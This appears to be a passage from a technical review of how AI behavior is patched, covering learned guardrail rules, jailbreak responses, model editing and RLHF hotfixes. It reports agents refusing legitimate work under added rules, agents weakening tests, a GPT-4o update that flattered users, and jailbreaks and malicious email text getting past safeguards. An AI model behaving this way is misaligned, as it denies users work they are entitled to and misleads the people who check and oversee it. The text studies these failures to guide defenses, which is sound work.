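The number of cases needed depends on how sure the engineers want to be. After *s* supporting cases and no contradictions, the probability that the rule errs more than 5% of the time is

$$\Pr(q > 0.05) = 0.95^{\,s+1}.$$

For an engineer who wants that probability below 5%, the answer is 58 supporting cases. VEPA's own experiments used a much looser setting, which asked only for even odds that the error rate was 5% or less. Contradictions raise the requirement quickly under either standard:

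| Contradicting cases | Supporting cases needed for even odds (VEPA's setting) | Supporting cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 58 |
| 1 | 32 | 91 |
| 2 | 51 | 121 |

The researchers chose even odds so that the set of active rules would grow quickly when feedback was scarce. The drawback is that 13 clean cases provide little evidence about rare errors, and the 95% upper bound on the rule's error rate is still about 19%.

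The stricter standard also takes longer to meet. If a rule matches one action in 1,000 and reviewers label half of all actions, collecting 58 cases takes about 116,000 actions, while collecting 13 takes 26,000. VEPA shortens the wait by counting old cases, including those that the model saw when it wrote the rule. *VEPA* acknowledges that this makes the evidence look better than it is. Counting only later cases, or old ones that the model never saw, would be safer but slower.

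The gate can also be stricter for rules that permit an action than for rules that refuse one, which makes sense where a leak does more harm than a delay. It continues to apply after a rule goes live and deactivates the rule if enough contradictions accumulate.

### How well VEPA worked

The experiments used 3,293 recorded examples of agent behavior from three collections. The guardrail made its decisions on each batch before receiving labels for half of the examples in it. AGrail and LiSA received the same feedback but stored what they learned in ordinary language. AGrail kept a growing safety checklist, and LiSA kept structured policy notes with their own evidence threshold.

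*VEPA* reports an F1 of about 0.86 for its method on the mixed stream, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail. With 10% of the feedback labels flipped at random, VEPA scored 0.81, LiSA 0.76 and AGrail 0.77, but random mistakes are easier to withstand than deliberately false feedback. With labels for only 5% of the cases, VEPA scored 0.79 and the best of the other methods scored 0.74.

These comparisons somewhat favor VEPA because they include only the actions its active rules decided, which were those for which it had enough evidence. All the systems judged the same actions. By the end, VEPA's rules decided roughly 80% to 89% of actions when the researchers ran the three collections separately. VEPA also led on the full mixed stream when a language model handled the remaining actions.

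If the two classes were roughly balanced, an F1 of 0.86 means that about one decision in seven was wrong, even though each active rule had supposedly shown an error rate of about 5% or less. The most likely explanation is that many rules did worse on new cases than on the cases used to approve them, which is expected when a loose approval test reuses its evidence.

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They scored every action in the stream and counted an abstention as a mistake. F1 fell by 0.13 without the verifier and by 0.03 without the evidence gate. Removing the gate left more rules active, which should have reduced abstentions, so the extra rules must have done more harm than good.

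None of these checks covers the language model that fills in the form. If the model records the supplier as internal or the spreadsheet as public, the refusal rule will not trigger, even if the program has verified the rule carefully. Text in a malicious email could cause such errors. Engineers can reduce the risk by taking fields from sources that don't need interpretation, such as the domain in the recipient's address or the label in the file's properties. VEPA may also miss harm that arises only from several innocent-looking steps together, because each rule applies to a single record.

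### Learning from failures alone or from every task

Unlike VEPA, which also learns from correct decisions, *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2026) derives its rules only from failures. It condenses 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 rules, each with a trigger, a prohibited action, any exceptions, a safe alternative and the stage of work where it applies. For example, if a test fails while an agent is fixing a bug, the agent must not weaken the test unless the task calls for that, and should repair the program instead.

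AgentGuard picks the rules relevant to each request and adds them to the agent's instructions, but no separate check enforces them.

Dai and Wang tried the rules on Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. They ran each of 100 new tasks three times with the rules and three times without. Every task contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, among otherwise legitimate steps. With the rules, the share of runs with improper behavior fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share completed properly rose from 21.7% to 35.0%.

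But the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of the runs with the rules, and in none of the runs without them. Reviewers credited the rules with preventing improper behavior in 129 runs. In 29 of those, the agent avoided the trap but left legitimate work undone. This happened even though the rules included exceptions and alternatives meant to prevent it.

The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, and this may have influenced their judgments. The 19.3% figure is also not an estimate for everyday work, where most tasks contain no trap.

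In *SafeCoEvo*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026) collect feedback on safety and success from every finished task, whether it went well or badly. This feedback can change the agent's safety instructions, memory, skills and permissions, as well as the policy for acting on warnings from a guard, a separate model that judges risky actions. The researchers retrain the guard at longer intervals, penalizing a missed danger more than a false alarm.

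On a stream of 1,024 tasks, 14.0% ended unsafely, compared with 24.1% under the strongest competing method. The agent completed 76.1% of the tasks, compared with 63.9%. Most of the extra completions came from the 620 tasks that involved deliberate attacks. The share of unsafe outcomes fell more on the other tasks (13.75 percentage points) than on the attack tasks (7.33). On 200 new attack tasks, the system had no unsafe outcomes and completed 88%, while a version that had never learned from experience had 20% unsafe outcomes and completed 2%.

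On 100 new tasks that tested general safety, however, the system that had learned did worse than the one that had not. It was unsafe on 23% of tasks, compared with 17%, and completed 68%, compared with 73%. These are differences of five or six tasks, and most of the gap disappeared after the guard was trained further. Still, a patch loop that has mostly processed attacks may be learning rules that don't suit other work.

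| System | What it learns from | What a patch changes | What the tests measured | A side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VEPA* | Correct and incorrect decisions | Formal rules that a program enforces | F1 and regressions | 3.8% of correct decisions broken |
| Dai and Wang | 461 failures | Instructions to the agent | Improper behavior, completed work, over-refusal | Over-refusal in 19.3% of runs |
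| Cheng and colleagues | Every finished task, with feedback | Instructions, memory, permissions and a guard model | Unsafe outcomes and task success | More unsafe outcomes on new general-safety tasks |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but they suggest why the choice of cases matters. AgentGuard's source material contained no successful runs to test a rule on, and the system's main fault was refusing too much.

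### Why accurate rules block so many legitimate requests

Over-blocking is hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare. Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A rule catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others, which sounds accurate. The totals are:

$$0.90 \times 100 = 90 \ \text{harmful}, \qquad 0.005 \times 999{,}900 \approx 5{,}000 \ \text{legitimate}.$$

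Only about one blocked request in 57 is harmful. For the rule to block no more legitimate requests than harmful ones, its false-positive rate would have to be 0.009% or lower. Showing that with 95% confidence would require testing the rule on about 33,000 legitimate requests and getting no false positives.

The problem grows as patches accumulate. If ten such rules make their mistakes independently, the share of legitimate requests that at least one of them blocks is

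$$1 - 0.995^{10} \approx 4.9\%,$$

or nearly 49,000 in the million. Real rules often overlap, and if all ten blocked the same requests the share would stay at 0.5%. An engineer can't tell which is the case by testing each new rule on its own, so the test has to include the whole set.

This arithmetic also affects the evidence gate, which measures how often a rule's own decisions are wrong. In the example, 98% of the rule's refusals are wrong, so a gate that used ordinary traffic would reject it. If the labeled cases instead came from a collection in which half the requests are harmful, as in VEPA's experiments, fewer than 1% of the same rule's refusals would be wrong, and it would pass. The gate protects users only if the labeled cases resemble real traffic. Often they won't, because people are more likely to report a failure than to report that nothing went wrong.

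### Rapid responses and false positives in Claude Fable 5

Developers are under the most pressure to patch a guardrail when someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues assumed that no safeguard would stop every jailbreak and studied how quickly a developer could adapt. They had a language model generate many variations of an attack from as few as one example, then trained a filter on them. The filter greatly reduced the success of the same kinds of attack but worked less well against unfamiliar variants.

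In June 2026 Anthropic had to quickly patch Claude Fable 5, a live product whose classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous uses. The US government imposed export controls on the model three days after its release, having learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the model returned on July 1. But the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase, so outsiders can't weigh it against the 99% block rate.

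The benefit may have been small, since in Anthropic's tests many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed criteria are how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on added capability. For the most severe class, Anthropic plans to deploy preliminary fixes immediately.

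Fable 5 was already blocking many legitimate requests by design before this patch. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic explains that a wider margin causes more false positives but gives more confidence of catching harmful requests. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct blocks and counts sessions instead of requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. But if harmful use is as rare as in the example above, most of those triggers would have been false positives.

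With more time, developers can narrow a guardrail considerably. Fable 5's original classifier blocked almost all biology queries. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe exempt harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. The new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and research with both beneficial and dangerous uses. If those tests reflect real use, most of the original blocks were of requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

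A blocked request to Fable 5 goes to a less capable Claude model, so after a false positive the user usually still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. This makes over-blocking less harmful but also easier to overlook. Anthropic initially hid one set of safeguards from users, those against using the model for frontier AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic later made them visible and apologized, but warned that users might see more false positives as it adapted its classifiers to new threats. Users who don't know a guardrail has intervened can't report the mistake, so the patch loop has no report of the failure to work from.

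## Editing a model's weights to change one behavior

Model editing is meant to correct a wrong association in a model's weights. A prompt line or a guardrail can stop the model from acting on the association, but leaves it in the weights. For example, an assistant that takes "Restricted" to mean "open to partners" may still give a new employee that definition, even if a guardrail blocks its emails.

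An edit is quick to compute once engineers have the weights. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports times of 12 to 19 seconds per edit for five methods on one graphics processor. But edits often disturb facts they should leave alone, and often fail to change conclusions that depend on the edited fact.

### A layer as a store of keys and values

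A language model passes text through a stack of layers, which represent it as vectors (lists of numbers). In one part of each layer, the feed-forward network, the model computes a vector *k* from the text so far and multiplies it by a matrix of weights *W*:

$$v = Wk.$$

Researchers call *k* a key and *v* a value because the matrix works somewhat like a lookup table. The word "Restricted" produces a key, and later layers use the resulting value to predict who may see such files. Every key uses the same numbers in *W*, so changing one entry can change others, which wouldn't happen in a real table.

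Locate-then-edit methods pick a layer that seems to supply the fact and change *W* there. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known one, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). To edit one fact, engineers take these steps:

1. Choose a layer. ROME's designers used causal tracing, which measures how much each internal state contributes to the model's answer.
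2. Run a prompt such as "Restricted files are open to" and record the key *k*\* that the model computes at the subject, "Restricted".
3. Adjust the layer's output numerically until the model completes the prompt with "staff only". The adjusted output is the new value *v*\*.
4. Calculate a new matrix *W*′ that turns *k*\* into *v*\* and disturbs other outputs as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, write in this form:

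$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(k^*)^\top C^{-1}k^*}.$$

Here *Wk*\* is the value that the key produced before the edit, so the first bracket is the change the engineers want. The symbol ⊤ turns a column of numbers into a row. *C*, usually called the key covariance, is the average of *kk*⊤ over the keys from a large sample of ordinary text, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. Including *C*⁻¹ steers the change away from directions that are common in ordinary text. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is called a rank-one matrix.

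*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces MEMIT, which extends the method to many facts at once. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and balances accuracy on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones. An attacker with access to the weights could use either method to plant a false fact.

The "locate" step is less informative than its name suggests. Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, cite earlier work that found no correlation between causal tracing results and editing success. They therefore edited the same layers as earlier researchers.

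### A worked example in two dimensions

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show where side effects come from. Let *W* and *C* both be the identity matrix, so that every key initially produces itself as its value. The engineers want the key *k*\* = (1, 0) to produce *v*\* = (0, 1). It currently produces (1, 0), so the change they want is (−1, 1), and the formula gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

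The edit works, since *W*′ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). But it also changes the value for (0.6, 0.8), the key of an unrelated fact, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). This shift of (−0.6, 0.6) is 60% of the intended change.

With these simple matrices, the shift for any key *k* is

$$(v^* - Wk^*)\,(k^* \cdot k),$$

so the side effect grows with the overlap between the two keys, which is 0.6 here. The key (0, 1) has no overlap with *k*\* and doesn't shift at all. In the manufacturer's assistant, the key for "Confidential" probably overlaps with the one for "Restricted" more than the key for "cafeteria" does. The engineers should therefore look for side effects among the other file labels first.

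### Protecting other facts by projection

If the engineers know which key they want to protect, they can remove its direction from the update. Call the protected key *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The projection matrix *P* = *I* − *uu*⊤ (where *I* is the identity matrix) removes the part of any vector that lies along *u*. The protected edit is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^*-Wk^*)\,(Pk^*)^\top}{(k^*)^\top P k^*} = W + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

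This still turns (1, 0) into (0, 1). The shift for the protected key is now zero, because 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.

The protection has a cost, though. The row in the update has grown from (1, 0), with length 1, to (1, −0.75), with length 1.25, so the whole update is 1.25 times as large. The extra force falls on keys that nobody protected. The key (0, 1), which the ordinary edit left alone, now shifts by (0.75, −0.75). If the protected key has length 1 and overlap *c* with the edited key, the update grows by a factor of

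$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-c^2}}.$$

At an overlap of 0.99 the factor is about 7, so a fact whose key is almost the same as the edited one is hard to protect.

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a large collection of keys at once, confining each edit to their null space, the set of directions that none of the protected keys use. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that in real models the keys typically use every direction to some extent, so there is no exact null space. AlphaEdit treats the least-used directions as empty, so each edit leaks slightly into old knowledge. In tests on Llama 3 8B, the leakage kept growing over 2,000 edits and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which doesn't use the projection.

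### What happens as edits accumulate

A patch loop would produce a stream of edits, and each would start from weights that the previous ones had changed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues explain why this can end in collapse. When *C* is the identity, each edit changes the squared size of the matrix (the sum of its squared entries) by

$$\frac{\|v^*\|^2-\|Wk^*\|^2}{\|k^*\|^2},$$

where *W* is the matrix just before the edit and the double bars stand for a vector's length. The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. In the worked example, the old and new values both had length 1, so the squared size stayed at 2. If the new value had been (0, 2), it would have risen to 5. In real models, a larger matrix tends to lead to larger new values at the next edit, which enlarge the matrix further. With MEMIT, Liu, Zhu and colleagues measured roughly exponential growth in Llama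 3 and in GPT-J, an older model, and the edits failed as the weights grew.

Collapse can begin after a few dozen edits. In *Beyond Memorization*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025) corrected three models' wrong answers to medical exam questions, then tested the models on other subjects. The table shows the percentage of grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and trivia (TriviaQA) questions that two of the models answered correctly.

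| Model | Test | Before | 50 MEMIT edits | 100 MEMIT edits | 100 AlphaEdit edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 77.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trivia | 51.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics | 81.9 | 65.9 | 1.1 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Trivia | 32.4 | 27.7 | 21.8 | 35.3 |

The Llama models edited with MEMIT eventually produced strings of random punctuation. Qwen's decline was easier to miss at first because it still solved most of the mathematics problems after 50 edits, but after 100 it solved almost none.

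AlphaEdit did more damage on topics close to the edited subject, though it looks nearly harmless in this table. After 100 edits, accuracy on the medical parts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 28.3% for Qwen and by 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen's mathematics score rose slightly after the same edits. A team that checked only general benchmarks would have missed the medical decline and concluded that the edits were safe.

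Chhetri and colleagues tested seven editing methods on three models that write code: CodeLlama 7B, CodeQwen1.5 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. They invented changes to Python functions, such as a new name or an extra required input, and edited the models to use the new versions. The edits came from a set of 469 examples. The table shows Pass@5, the probability that at least one of five generated programs passes all its tests, on tasks whose functions had not changed. All three models scored 1.00 before editing, and the table lists their scores in the order above.

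| Method | What it changes | Pass@5 after one edit | Pass@5 after successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | No weights; it looks up corrections in a separate store | 0.92, 0.93, 0.83 | 0.92, 0.95, 0.81 |
| FT-L | One layer, by limited training | 0.88, 0.92, 0.80 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.33 |
| MALMEN | Five layers, using a second network to predict the changes | 0.68, 0.67, 0.61 | 0.00 for all three |
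| ROME | One layer, by formula | 0.45, 0.75, 0.36 | 0.00 for all three |
| MEMIT | Five layers, by formula | 0.37, 0.81, 0.28 | 0.00 for all three |

On tasks that needed the edited functions, MALMEN, ROME and MEMIT also fell to 0.00 after successive edits. PMET, a relative of MEMIT, scored zero on both sets of tasks. After PMET's edits, CodeQwen wrote "defdefdef" over and over. Python can accept an unbroken string like this as a valid name, so at least one of the five programs compiled on nearly every task, but none passed its tests.

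Even a single ROME or MEMIT edit broke more than half of the unrelated tasks on two of the three models. GRACE held up well, probably because it leaves the original weights unchanged and substitutes a stored value only when the model's internal state matches a stored key. But keeping the weights fixed doesn't guarantee stability, since A-GRACE, a variant with a trained matching step, fell to 0.00 on two of the three models.

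### Repairs for long sequences of edits

Several groups have tried to make edits last. Liu, Zhu and colleagues use norm-anchor scaling, which breaks the feedback loop by rescaling each new value to the typical length of such values in the unedited model. BetaEdit extends AlphaEdit's method with a penalty for leakage. It also protects earlier edits along with the original knowledge, and recalculates the protected directions every 1,000 edits.

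*Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents SPHERE, which weakens the part of each update that lies along the main directions of the original weight matrix. MOSE, from Xu and colleagues, multiplies the matrix by a rotation or reflection instead of adding to it, so the matrix's norm can't grow.

All four groups tested their methods on Llama 3 8B with CounterFact, a set of deliberately false statements to write into a model. The last column shows how well the model still answered questions that the edits should not have affected.

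| Method | Number of edits | Successful edits | Other answers still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-anchor scaling | 20,877 | 98.0% | 60.4%, down from 89.8% |
| BetaEdit | 10,000 | 73.2% | 10.2%, down from 21.8% |
| SPHERE | 15,000, in batches of 100 | 52.9% | 5.0%, down from 18.1% |
| MOSE | 4,000 | 98.9% | 89.7% |

The scoring rules differ between studies, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. But with each of the first three methods, the model lost a large share of its correct answers to other questions. With BetaEdit, it got fewer than half as many right as before. Yet its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 60.1 after 300 edits to 57.4 after 10,000. CounterFact's test questions are about subjects similar to the edited ones, where keys are most likely to overlap, while MMLU covers a wide range of fields, from law to chemistry.

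Stable weights don't guarantee that other facts stay unchanged either. In the two-dimensional example, any rotation or reflection that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) must also move the key (0, 1) by about 1.41, while ROME's update doesn't move it. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to change one fact without disturbing others. MOSE's calculation also includes the knowledge to be preserved, which helps explain its high score in the last column.

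The size of the improvements depends partly on the methods each group chose for comparison. Liu, Zhu and colleagues report that rescaling delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 edits to 1,500, and AlphaEdit's from 4,000 to more than 21,000. However, their experiments set *C* to the identity, which removes the usual protection for common keys. In Liu, Liu and Li's tests, a version of MEMIT that took earlier edits into account still had a success rate of 87.1% after 5,000 edits but had failed completely by 10,000. The results also depend on the model. Liu, Gu and colleagues stopped at 5,000 edits on Qwen2.5 7B because further edits caused severe collapse with every method, including their own.

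Few teams will need 10,000 edits to correct an assistant's behavior. A team with a few dozen can keep the original weights and a list of its corrections, and recompute all the edits together from those weights whenever the list changes. MEMIT is designed for such batches. Recomputing them this way should avoid the feedback between successive edits, but it doesn't remove the overlap between keys, so the team would still have to test the result.

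### Consequences that an edit misses

A correction should also change whatever follows from the corrected fact. If only staff may see restricted files, then a supplier may not see them, and a contractor may not have a summary of one. Researchers call these consequences ripple effects. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2024) measured them in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, most methods often failed to carry a change through to related facts.

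The formula suggests why. It changes the values of keys that overlap with *k*\*, and overlap depends on how the model represents the text, not on what the edit logically implies. A question about contractors might produce a key with little overlap, so its answer would stay the same when it should change. The answer about "Confidential" files might change when it should not.

Chen and colleagues tested this on medical knowledge by asking about the same facts in new clinical scenarios. After single AlphaEdit edits, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 43.9% of the edited questions in one exam collection and 31.2% of the scenario questions. It had answered all of them wrongly before the edits. Some of the gain may be luck, since guessing among the original exam's four options would get about 25% right.

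They had more success when they edited in the reasoning behind the correct answer instead of the answer alone. The model wrote this reasoning itself, using a reference text. Performance improved by 6% to 11% on average, depending on the model. The manufacturer's engineers could likewise edit in a sentence explaining why suppliers and contractors may not see restricted files. Someone should check the explanation first, because the model might get it wrong.

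### Why success rates depend on the test

Published success rates for the same method vary enormously. The results below are all for AlphaEdit on versions of Llama 3 8B, with facts from CounterFact. They include tests from *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026), which presents a rival method based on further training.

| Study | Facts edited | Facts per update | AlphaEdit's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
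| Liu, Liu and Li | 300 | 1 | 97.3% |
| Jeong and colleagues | 3,000 | 100 | 80.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 4,000 | 1 | 90.2% |
| Liu, Liu and Li | 5,000 | 1 | 0.0% |
| Xu and colleagues | 5,000 | 10 | 82.2% |
| Liu, Gu and colleagues | 15,000 | 100 | 4.4% |
| Liu, Zhu and colleagues | 20,877 | 1 | 66.3% |

The number of edits can't explain this pattern, because the score is 66.3% after 20,877 edits but zero after 5,000 in another study. The studies differ in their settings, implementations and definitions of success. Under CounterFact's standard rule, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues follow, an edit succeeds if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, even if it would give neither answer. An edit to a ruined model therefore counts as a success about half the time by chance. In Liu, Zhu and colleagues' test, MEMIT scored 51.0% when the model could no longer do ordinary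 language tasks. Liu, Gu and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice, and MEMIT scored zero in their test.

The way a test collects answers can also affect its results. Many studies use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator supplies the correct beginning of the answer before the model predicts each next piece. Real users don't supply that beginning, so a model can get credit for an answer it wouldn't give them. For example, if the right answer is "staff in the finance department", a model that would have started with "partners" still gets credit for predicting "department" after "staff in the finance".

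Jeong and colleagues cite *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) for the finding that this practice can overstate success, and they test their own edits by letting the model write freely. Chen and colleagues describe the same paper as showing that editing fails catastrophically on realistic question-answering. In their own medical tests, nearly all the methods corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers, although earlier studies had reported over 90% on general facts.

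Even an accurate success rate doesn't measure how much an edit damages the model's other answers. In Jeong and colleagues' tests on Llama 3, 99.8% of 3,000 CounterFact edits succeeded with a method called LocFT-BF, but only 1.9% of the model's answers to unrelated prompts were preserved. Their own method, KLOD, succeeded almost as often and preserved 44.8% of those answers, but its edits carried over to reworded questions less often (47.4%, compared with 55.8% for LocFT-BF).

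A model can also pass a test without having learned the correction. Chhetri and colleagues checked whether programs that passed their tests used the edited function. CodeLlama with limited fine-tuning reached a Pass@5 of 0.40, but on more than half of the problems it solved, every passing program avoided the edited function. When the researchers wrote ten problems that required the edited functions, no method scored above 0.20. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the original models had scored between 0.40 and 0.80 with the old functions.

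A useful test of the "Restricted" edit would therefore have the assistant write complete answers and carry out whole tasks. It should include reworded questions, other file labels, and cases that follow from the rule, such as a contractor's request for a summary. The engineers should check both whether the email was acceptable and which rule the assistant applied, because an assistant that stopped attaching files altogether would also avoid the leak.

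### Editing facts and editing conduct

Locate-then-edit methods suit statements with a clear subject, such as "Restricted files are open to staff only". Many behavior patches instead concern conduct, such as requiring the assistant to check the recipient before it attaches any file, or to refuse to help someone break into a computer. Such a rule has no single subject to supply the key, and it has to apply to requests that share few words.

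Liu, Liu and Li tested taking the key from the last word of the prompt instead of from the subject. The last word is often a common one such as "is", so the keys for different edits overlap heavily. After 300 edits to Llama 3, the success rate was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% for keys taken from the subject. After 2,000 edits, it was zero, compared with 95.6%. They also warn that their method performs poorly with several edits to the same subject and with long or complex prompts, both of which are likely when engineers correct an assistant's conduct.

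These were still edits of facts. The code experiments are somewhat closer to editing behavior because they tried to change how a model does a task, but the models rarely adopted the new function. Neither experiment tried to make a model safer. The general tests in the studies above cover skills such as mathematics, reading and factual recall, but not whether the model refuses harmful requests or answers harmless ones.

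Questions about breaking into a server and questions about protecting one may produce similar keys. If they do, an edit meant to stop a model from helping with break-ins could make it refuse both, even if its mathematics score stays the same. An engineer making this edit would have to measure the model's responses to both kinds of question.

All of the experiments also used models whose weights anyone can download, so they don't show that any developer edits a production model this way. The documented repairs to Grok, Claude Code and Claude Fable 5 changed prompts, settings, program code or classifiers. A company can edit the weights of an open model it runs on its own computers, but usually not those of a model it rents through a provider.

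## Retraining on feedback as a quick fix

Further training is better than model editing for correcting how a model behaves, because it doesn't depend on there being one specific fact to change. To correct the manufacturer's assistant, the engineers could train it on several hundred pairs of emails. In each pair, they would mark the email written after checking who the recipient is as the better one. But training makes any behavior that earns a high score more likely, including behavior nobody meant to encourage.

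### How a reward moves a model

An RLHF hotfix starts from the deployed model, which gives answer *y* to request *x* with probability π_old(*y* | *x*). The reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), scores how good each answer is. It often comes from a separate reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In the usual version of this model, a reward difference of 1 means a predicted chance of about 73% that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer.

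If the reward were all that counted, training would push the model toward whatever text scored highest, including nonsense that the reward model happens to overrate. Engineers therefore usually subtract a penalty for leaving the old model. Training looks for the new model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_old) over the new model's answers. It is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge. A larger β penalizes divergence more heavily.

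This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, write *r* as β log exp(*r*/β) and combine the two terms. The objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}\big).$$

The first part doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π_new. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a common method, uses this solution to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

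The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/β). Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### A frank answer and a flattering one

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. Before the update, the model points out the flaw with probability 0.7 and praises the plan with probability 0.3. With β = 1, a reward of 1 for frankness multiplies the frank answer's weight by *e*, about 2.72, which raises it to 0.7 × 2.72 ≈ 1.90, while the weight of praise stays at 0.30. The frank answer's probability therefore rises from 70% to 1.90/2.20, or 86%.

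The engineers then add a signal for user approval, which gives the flattering answer a score of 1.5. That answer's weight rises to 0.3 × *e*^1.5 ≈ 1.34, and the frank answer's share falls to 1.90/3.25.

| Rewards in use | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (old model) | 70% | 30% |
| 1 for frankness | 86% | 14% |
| 1 for frankness and 1.5 for user approval of flattery | 59% | 41% |

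The model is less frank after training, even though nobody reduced the reward for frankness. If approval were worth more than about 1.85, the model would flatter more than half the time.

The penalty gives little protection against this. The divergence from the old model is about 0.07 with the frankness reward alone and about 0.03 with both rewards, so by that measure the more flattering model has changed less. Raising β to 2 restrains the shift, and the frank answer keeps 65% with both rewards. But the frankness reward alone would then raise it only to 79%, so a stronger penalty also weakens the intended correction.

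Real training only approximates this solution because it stops after a limited number of steps. It also can't adjust each request separately, as the formula can, because the model uses the same weights for all requests. A reward for praising business plans may therefore also make the model more agreeable about a user's plan to stop taking medication. Engineers normally compute the penalty on the requests used for training, so it may not reflect changes in how the model responds to other requests.

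### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it put pleasing users ahead of honesty or their own interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

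This was a routine update, one of five major ones to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, as in the example above. Memory also made the problem worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

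OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a measured rate of sycophancy before or after the update, and the longer one calls its explanation an early assessment. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

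The update passed nearly all of OpenAI's checks before release. Its results on offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, were generally good. None of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, discouraged it. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas this update put the users themselves at risk.

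OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test partly measured the same approval that the model had just been trained to win. A flattering model could do well because of its flattery. A team that adds a reward signal needs at least one test that doesn't depend on that signal.

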